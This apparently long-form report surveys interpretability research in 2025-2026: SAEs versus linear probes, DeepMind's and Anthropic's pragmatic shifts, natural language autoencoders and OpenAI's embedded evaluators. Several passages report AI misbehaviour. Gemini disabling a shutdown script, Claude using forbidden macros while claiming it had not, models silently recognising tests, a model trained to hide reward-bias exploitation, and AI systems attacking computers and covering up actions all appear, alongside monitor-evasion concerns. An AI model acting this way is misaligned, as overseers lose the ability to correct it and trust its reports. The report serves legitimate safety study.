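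The team was also recruiting around this time. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists a hiring notice for applied interpretability research alongside the SAE post. In July, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he did not want people to conclude they should "massively scale down" investment in the field. Probes take far less computing power to train than SAEs, so his team may well have needed less of it after the change, but that would not mean it had fewer researchers. The wider strategy it announced in December 2025 also changed the team's research rather than DeepMind's spending.

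### Did the experiment test SAEs at all?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even if an SAE perfectly split a model's activations into concepts that people understand, a probe using a few of them might not handle unfamiliar data much better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Because that claim is about interpretability in general, he thought its failure should lower people's confidence in the whole field, not only in SAEs.

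Marks also didn't count a linear probe as interpretability if its user only wants a classifier and never studies the direction it finds. By that definition, a method from outside the field had outperformed SAEs. Nanda, however, calls probes an interpretability technique. The choice of definition determines whether DeepMind's move from SAEs to probes was a change of tools or a partial departure from interpretability.

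Marks would have accepted a test in which someone reads the feature descriptions and decides which features a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done something similar with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related features without needing labelled examples that isolated gender. Other researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks agreed that this made the result less impressive, but still thought the approach could help where suitable labelled data are hard to get.

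A small experiment from February 2025 suggests that choosing features by their descriptions would not have fixed DeepMind's SAE probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a language model rank features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. Both gains were much smaller than the probes' original drop on that data.

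Nanda replied to Marks that he had changed his mind because of many results, not just this one. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to the linear probe. Because the gap was so large, he suspected that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not one of the model's concepts. He acknowledged that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment. Arthur Conmy, a member of the team, had become less optimistic about interpretability as a whole.

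Another objection, from a commenter on the post, was that the researchers had started with a human definition of harm, but the model might have a slightly different concept. An SAE could represent the model's concept perfectly and still do badly on human labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request. That would better test whether an SAE describes the model. But DeepMind's test was fair for a company that wants to block harmful requests, because the company has to apply its own definition of harm.

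### Other comparisons

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a much broader comparison, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising basketball players and ungrammatical sentences. It was not fully independent of DeepMind's study, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors. The researchers trained several kinds of classifier and used whichever did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

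In one of their examples, a feature failed on unfamiliar data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature never fired on the French phrase, whereas Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature had worked in several languages.

Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Its probes used the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent when the probes used only the last token. But the share fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers also let the competing probes learn which tokens to focus on. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of the researchers recalled that SAEs repeatedly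 looked promising until the team found a strong enough alternative.

By contrast, SAE probes usually beat ordinary probes in OpenAI's study of activation monitoring, published a month after DeepMind's. Which kind works better may therefore depend on the task or on the quality of the SAEs.

*AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, gives further independent support to DeepMind's result. On two Gemma models, asking the model to include a concept worked better than every method of steering its activations. The benchmark also tested how well different methods could detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods did better than SAEs.

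Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They found that SAEs could steer a model about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, if researchers selected and labelled the features properly. Some of the poor results in *AxBench* may therefore have come from using the wrong features.

Steering can also have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal features made a model resist jailbreaks better but perform worse on ordinary tasks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), however, reports that removing selected directions protected a model against harmful inputs without reducing its general reasoning ability.

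### Are the dictionaries wrong?

With artificial data, researchers know the true features, so they can check whether an SAE finds them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, though they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from mostly wrong features. This casts doubt on work from 2024, when DeepMind and others judged new designs largely by how well they rebuilt activations.

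In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing SAEs on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training. The earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions shows why such combinations are difficult. If A is present at strength 1 and B at strength 2, the activations are (0, 1.73). The reading for A is zero, so both a simple SAE and a linear probe trained on one concept at a time would miss A. But a program that searches for the smallest set of features that adds up to (0, 1.73) will find A and B at the right strengths.

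Such a program recovered the concepts almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the true feature directions, but it did not close the gap when they gave it the directions an SAE had learned. The main fault was therefore in the SAE's dictionary of directions rather than in how its encoder used them. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, searching with a dictionary learned by another method beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. But that method also failed to learn good dictionaries when the number of concepts was large, so it is not yet a replacement for SAEs.

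This supports the DeepMind team's suspicion that its SAEs had noisy or missing features. It also weakens the case for giving up on dictionaries, since a better way of learning them might fix the problem.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position*, by Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues, offered a way to reconcile the conflicting results. SAEs lost in tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, add or remove, but did well when researchers were looking for unknown concepts, which a linear probe cannot suggest. For example, researchers used SAEs to find out what makes people click on a headline.

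Nanda drew the same distinction in December 2025. He said SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations when researchers did not know what was happening in a model, but worked less well than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers roughly knew which concept they wanted. OpenAI's discovery of the toxic persona feature fits this account, since the researchers knew how the model misbehaved but not which features were responsible.

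Nanda's favourite example was an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team with access to an SAE won so quickly that its New York member finished before its West Coast members had started. The West Coast members formed a separate team, which did less well. But Marks later noted that searching the model's training data by meaning, which needs no interpretability tools, was also effective.

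Simpler methods can sometimes lead to discoveries too. SAE features helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended with a full stop, while human-written ones usually ended with a space. They could have found this with an ordinary probe by running it on millions of other tokens and seeing where it was most active. SAEs are more convenient for this because many of their features already have labels, but there is still little evidence that they reveal things other methods cannot.

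### How good are linear probes?

DeepMind's result also made linear probes look more useful as safety monitors. Nanda explained that the jailbroken model no longer refused the harmful request but still recognised that it was harmful. A probe can detect that recognition directly. It is also cheap enough to run on every request, whereas having another language model check each one might cost 100 times as much, according to Wiblin's summary.

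Nanda still thought the 99.9 per cent figure would impress people more than it should. The jailbreaks in the experiment were designed to stop a model from refusing, not to fool a probe, and few people had yet had the chance to attack one.

Probes can also wrongly flag harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of models. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29 and 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. A cut-off that worked on one dataset did not carry over to another. AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it measures only whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while a working monitor needs a cut-off above which requests are blocked.

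## Has interpretability research shrunk, or changed its purpose?

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted their interpretability teams from explaining whole models to working on specific safety problems. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, and Anthropic's announced a similar one a year later. Both companies appear to have redirected the research without cutting the effort they put into it, though less of the work now fits the strict definition of mechanistic interpretability.

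### North Stars and proxy tasks

DeepMind lowered the priority of SAEs in March 2025 as part of a larger change. On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team had spent the past year moving away from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Under their new approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability, they judge research by its success on concrete safety tasks rather than by how completely it explains a model.

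Disappointing results were one reason. SAEs still lost some of the information in a model's activations, and the error showed no sign of going away. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Leading models had also begun to write long chains of thought and use tools before answering, while most interpretability methods explain the prediction of a single token. But the newer models were more useful to study, because they did things earlier ones had not, such as recognising safety tests.

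Under the new approach, a project usually starts with a North Star, a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work). The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. For example, developers want to know how future models will behave when nobody is testing them. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently in tests, and the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it.

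Proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on such a task and still miss strategic deception. Nanda, Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether success on a task would convince them that they were closer to the North Star, and look for another task if it wouldn't.

They also try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering and probing. Their main example was the steering vector that Lindsey's team at Anthropic had used to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. The team made it from just two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Nanda described this approach as "incredibly stupid methods", but SAEs did no better, despite the years the field had spent on them.

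DeepMind's own example was even simpler. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and saw that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that Gemini always complied once they added to the instructions that shutdown took priority.

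That study examined no activations. The researchers accepted that their approach was broader than mechanistic interpretability and did not much care what their team was called. DeepMind could therefore keep every member of the team and still do much less mechanistic interpretability than before.

The team also aimed for a lower standard of proof. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but poor at being complete or precise. They wanted to gather enough evidence about a single harmful action to tell whether the model had been scheming or confused, and no longer hoped to prove that a model was safe.

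### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026, towards research with a quicker safety benefit. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey wrote that its priorities had changed over the past year. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be practical.

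The team was also responding to other safety methods becoming less informative. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, but newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. White-box monitoring could catch some of what the written reasoning leaves out.

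Real incidents gave Anthropic's interpretability team more work. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The team helped investigate why, often by working out what the model had been "thinking" when it acted. The company also wanted to predict how training would affect a model's behaviour. Its attempts to shape Claude's character often changed what Claude did only in narrow contexts.

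To meet these needs, the team is trying to detect misaligned intentions that Claude doesn't express and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, though not yet as its main defence.

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
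|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Complete reverse-engineering of networks | Full understanding of a network's mechanisms |
| New aim | Safety problems with measurable proxy tasks | Monitoring, finding the causes of misbehaviour, and basic science |
| When results should arrive | Within about 10 years, ideally within 2 to 5 | Immediately or within 6 to 18 months |
| Main reasons | Slow progress, and more capable models to study | Less informative chains of thought, and real incidents |

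Anthropic's timetable is the shorter of the two, even though its chief executive asked the whole field in 2025 to work towards a full scan of a model's faults. Anthropic probably did not take the idea from DeepMind. Nanda, Engels and colleagues thanked Lindsey as one of the people who had argued for these points before they did. They also noted that, unlike them, his team follows its curiosity first and mostly uses objective tasks as a final check.

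### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, is the clearest product of the new priorities. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text instead of a short list of features that someone still has to interpret.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the same language model. One, the target, is the model they want to understand, and it does not change. Training then works as follows:

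1. The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one token in one layer. Call this list of numbers $h$.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with $h$ inserted where a word would normally go. It writes a description, $z$, of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the activations, $\hat{h}$.
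4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this possible.

Both copies are therefore trained on the same reconstruction error, which the researchers also convert into a score:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If guessing $\bar{h}$ every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

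An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a model might be tracking at the end of each text. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Later versions seem to have avoided this. Paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which would be unlikely if the information were hidden in the exact wording.

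To test whether a description captured something that affected Claude's behaviour, the researchers edited one. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the NLA's description at that point mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions of the description into activations. They then used the difference between the two as a steering vector. Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

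The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it appeared at several tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is no comparable way to check claims about what Claude is thinking.

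### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros, a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its output did not explain why, but the NLA's descriptions referred to misleading the task's grader.

NLAs also suggested that Claude often recognised tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

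These percentages are better for comparing tests than for measuring how often Claude knows it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of them mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would have given higher figures. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude had openly expressed. But the measurements fell when the researchers made test questions more realistic and rose when they steered Claude towards thinking it was being tested, so they probably do reflect some real awareness.

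A more demanding test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its early training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor passed the test if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

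Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and auditors without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with SAEs. Most attempts with an NLA still failed, but the result is a meaningful advance because earlier auditors had relied on finding the incriminating training data, which may be rare or absent in a real case.

The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. An NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, though it did mention some of the specific biases. When auditors could search the early training data, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further advantage.

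Cost is another limit. The main stage of training an NLA on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $1,700, but Anthropic's own models are probably much more expensive to work with. Reading activations with an NLA also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per description, it would have to write 5 million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, while a linear probe can check every token with very little compute.

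### The case for continuing the ambitious work

The weaknesses of NLAs are a reason to do mechanistic research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a statement. The verbaliser might also add its own guesses about what the target model was thinking. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, but mechanistic methods could still detect it.

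A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that NLAs fail as explanations and as monitors. It blames the use of task scores, which reward methods for beating a simple baseline rather than for producing understanding. The criticism of NLAs as explanations is fair, but the audits are a reason not to dismiss them as safety tools, since NLAs led researchers to the faulty training data that made Claude answer in Russian.

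A commenter on DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that a team demanding a clear route to impact within 10 years may rule out the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection in the announcement and accepted that it might be right. They said that members of their team disagreed about how much open-ended research to do, and they wanted part of the field to continue it, but they thought too many researchers were already drawn to it because they enjoyed it.

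Leo Gao's work at OpenAI gives practical support to the ambitious programme. The month before DeepMind's announcement, he and his colleagues published the study of sparse language models, which have most of their connections removed. Their circuit for nested lists was complete enough that they could predict a mistake before seeing the model make it. A behavioural test finds such a mistake only if someone happens to try the right input. DeepMind's team acknowledged some progress on sparse models but saw no sign that they would become efficient enough for leading systems. Gao and colleagues agreed that the models were inefficient, and proposed bridges between sparse and ordinary models as a way around this.

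### A return to neurons

The ambitious programme gained unexpected support in late 2026. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. But in January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could be used to describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features. They traced circuits using neurons, without training a dictionary.

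In October, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition, including evidence he had helped to produce. He reported that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons that, according to *Zoom In*, stored the car signal. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its design but the same size and training data. At least 99 per cent of the neurons in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's.

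Cammarata then examined Qwen3-32B, one of Alibaba's language models, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent of these positive and negative sides had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related ones. He thinks many apparently unrelated meanings arise as a neuron's role gradually expands. For example, one neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

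The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary work, and Cammarata warned that it depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what counts as one job. But his change of mind is more persuasive because his reputation was tied to the older view.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggested the same in November. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. Both times it makes the word "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

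Using neurons could also reduce the computation needed for some safety work, because they come with the model and need no further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

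Readable neurons do not make a whole model easy to understand, because so many of them are active at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, called neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. A pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026), then tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5 per cent, but the largest has far more neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many.

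The new findings therefore weaken one of DeepMind's reasons for giving up on complete explanations, superposition, but they have much less effect on the others. Even if every neuron had a clear label, researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them interact over a long chain of thought.

### A smaller effort or a redirected one?

The best evidence that the two companies redirected their research is that many of the same people stayed and did the new work. DeepMind's announcement had eight authors, including Rajamanoharan and Conmy, who had led the company's main SAE papers, and McDougall, who did most of the work on Gemma Scope 2. At Anthropic, Ameisen and Lindsey led the circuit-tracing research and then co-wrote the NLA paper.

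By the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers were also auditing models before release, investigating incidents and building monitors, none of which had been a major part of their work in 2023. Training NLAs takes substantial computing power, since it involves two additional copies of a language model. Anthropic is unlikely to have taken all this on with a much smaller team.

The wider field also kept growing despite pessimism about full explanations. When Wiblin interviewed Nanda, the number of researchers had risen from a handful to hundreds in five years, though Nanda had come to think the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* still estimated only 30 to 60 full-time researchers on pragmatic interpretability, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse engineering.

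The ambitious part of the work probably shrank at both companies but did not disappear. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new research on SAEs in June. That research and the November studies of neurons both came from the fellowship programme, which may mean Anthropic's permanent staff were spending more time on immediate safety problems.

Spending on mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense has probably fallen at DeepMind and Anthropic, since steering vectors and NLAs use a model's activations but do not identify the parts and steps that produce its behaviour. Spending on interpretability as a whole has more likely been redirected than reduced. Neither company publishes a budget that would confirm this, and other developers may have changed course without announcing it. "Most people pivot quietly," one long-standing critic of the field wrote in reply to DeepMind's announcement.

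## Why did interpretability attract new money and access in 2026?

In 2026 investors valued Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, at more than a billion dollars, and OpenAI considered buying it for several times as much. Goodfire stayed independent, but in November OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's interest probably came more from its own security incidents, and from models' written reasoning becoming harder to rely on, than from Anthropic's example.

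### What Goodfire sells

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in 2024. Ho, the chief executive, had worked with Balsam at a recruitment software company, and McGrath had led DeepMind's study of chess concepts in AlphaZero. Goodfire says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the two developers that Amodei had urged to do more.

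In 2025, less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million from Anthropic and at least six other investors, led by Menlo Ventures. The money was meant to expand Goodfire's research and develop Ember, its main product at the time. *Goodfire vs OpenAI*, a page on a website that compares companies, reports that Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in a round led by B Capital. It also lists Salesforce Ventures, Lightspeed and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as investors. That money arrived months before OpenAI's security incidents, so the incidents cannot explain it.

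The investors were presumably betting that other companies would pay to understand their models. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, lists possible uses, including explaining decisions, meeting safety rules and removing nationalist bias from models trained abroad. Goodfire also wants to use interpretability to extract things models have learned about the world that people don't yet know.

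Goodfire has since moved towards the training process. Ember let customers inspect and change a finished model's features, while Silico, which it released in 2026, lets engineers inspect a model and adjust it during training. Ai2 describes the problem such a product addresses: when a newly trained model misbehaves, its developer has to work out what changed, which examples caused it, and whether a correction would undo improvements elsewhere.

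Goodfire wants to use what researchers find inside a model to guide what the model learns, an approach it calls "intentional design". Amodei had advised developers to be very hesitant about a similar practice. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam and McGrath took seriously the worry that a model trained this way could learn to fool its monitors. They acknowledged that their techniques were immature and probably should not yet be used on leading models. But they argued that AI was advancing too fast to leave any approach unexplored, and that the risk depended on the details of the method.

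### OpenAI considers buying it

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the company. While staff tried to work out how, Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's reported valuation in February.

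Exploring a purchase is not the same as making an offer. The price would be a poor measure of how much OpenAI wanted to spend on interpretability research, because a start-up's buyer pays for its possible future sales as well as its staff and software. Large technology companies also often pay partly in their own shares.

The two companies also discussed a partnership. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who did interpretability research at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata argues, OpenAI could inspect each new model more quickly.

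The best available explanation of why the talks ended is second-hand. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised The Information as reporting that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. "Valuable" could plausibly mean either more useful to the world or worth more money. Sequoia argues on its page about the Ho interview that independent research across several laboratories speeds up progress, and Google and Anthropic would be unlikely to show their models to a subsidiary of OpenAI. But Goodfire also had a financial reason to wait, because its price might have quadrupled in a few months.

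If Anthropic still held its shares, a sale would have earned it money but given a competitor the technology it had helped to fund.

### Outsiders inside OpenAI

OpenAI's eventual agreement with Goodfire was part of a wider programme of embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work within an AI developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) traces the idea's sudden popularity to September 2026, when leaders of AI companies called for limits on the pace of development and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. Anthropic promised evaluators access similar to its employees', and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

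Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, had been arguing for such access. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, and it may behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo wanted the job of embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in making this argument, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

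OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups on 16 November. METR tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, and Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

| Organisation | What it examines | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some employees |
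| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor them and find faults | The internals of OpenAI's models, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and records from OpenAI's monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, and selected tests |

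Goodfire's task differs from the other three. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that Goodfire's findings would be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who would use them to make its models safer. Goodfire would also publish some of what it learned. The passage gives no end date for the work, whereas Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and Transluce has six weeks from early December.

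It also leaves open which models Goodfire may study and whether it will see their training data. OpenAI said that assessors would receive training data, source code and other material, but only as each evaluation requires. Goodfire would need the training data to trace a fault to particular examples, as it did with Ai2's data.

### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the general principles for outside assessors that OpenAI had laid out in September. One principle is that a developer should have time to fix a problem before the finding becomes public. That is normal practice for software vulnerabilities, where early publication can help attackers. The case for delay is less clear when a model is found to deceive its users,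 who may want to know at once.

Transluce and Apollo have described their conditions in more detail than OpenAI described Goodfire's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

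Apollo negotiated some protection against selective redaction. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Goodfire's terms may be different. But if OpenAI applied Transluce's rule on internal models to Goodfire, the effect would be much larger, because a model still in training hasn't been released. Goodfire could find something important in a training run and have to keep it private, perhaps permanently if OpenAI never released the model.

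### How far the access falls short

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, was pleased that OpenAI had chosen four credible groups when nobody was forcing it to, but he thought the access clearly fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz took the omission as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge.

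Other critics pointed to specific restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to employees matters because they know about problems that an outsider would not think to look for. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches them.

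OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

Both descriptions can be true, because access can be deep in one area and absent in others. But the critics have the better case on whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise. Transluce agreed to the terms and intends to keep working with OpenAI, yet it wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo also complained in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During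 AI Safety Pilot*.

These limits matter less for Goodfire if its job is to debug. An engineer tracing a fault in one training run needs a lot of access to that run and very little to Slack. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, said that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak was in dispute with OpenAI, but his distinction is useful, and Goodfire's role looks much more like a specific job. Mowshowitz compared that role to contract work and was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

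### When written reasoning becomes less useful

OpenAI also had a technical reason to want that help. Developers have mostly monitored their models by reading what the models write, but by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had found that their newest models' chains of thought were becoming less informative.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) shows how much of a developer's case for safety depends on readable reasoning. Apollo argues that a developer should be able to support four claims about a model:

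1. Training did not reward it for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. It never tried to while the developer was using it internally.
4. If it had reasoned about doing so, someone would have detected it.

The last claim supports the others. Finding no attempt at subversion in a year of internal records is reassuring only if an attempt would have left a trace that an auditor could recognise.

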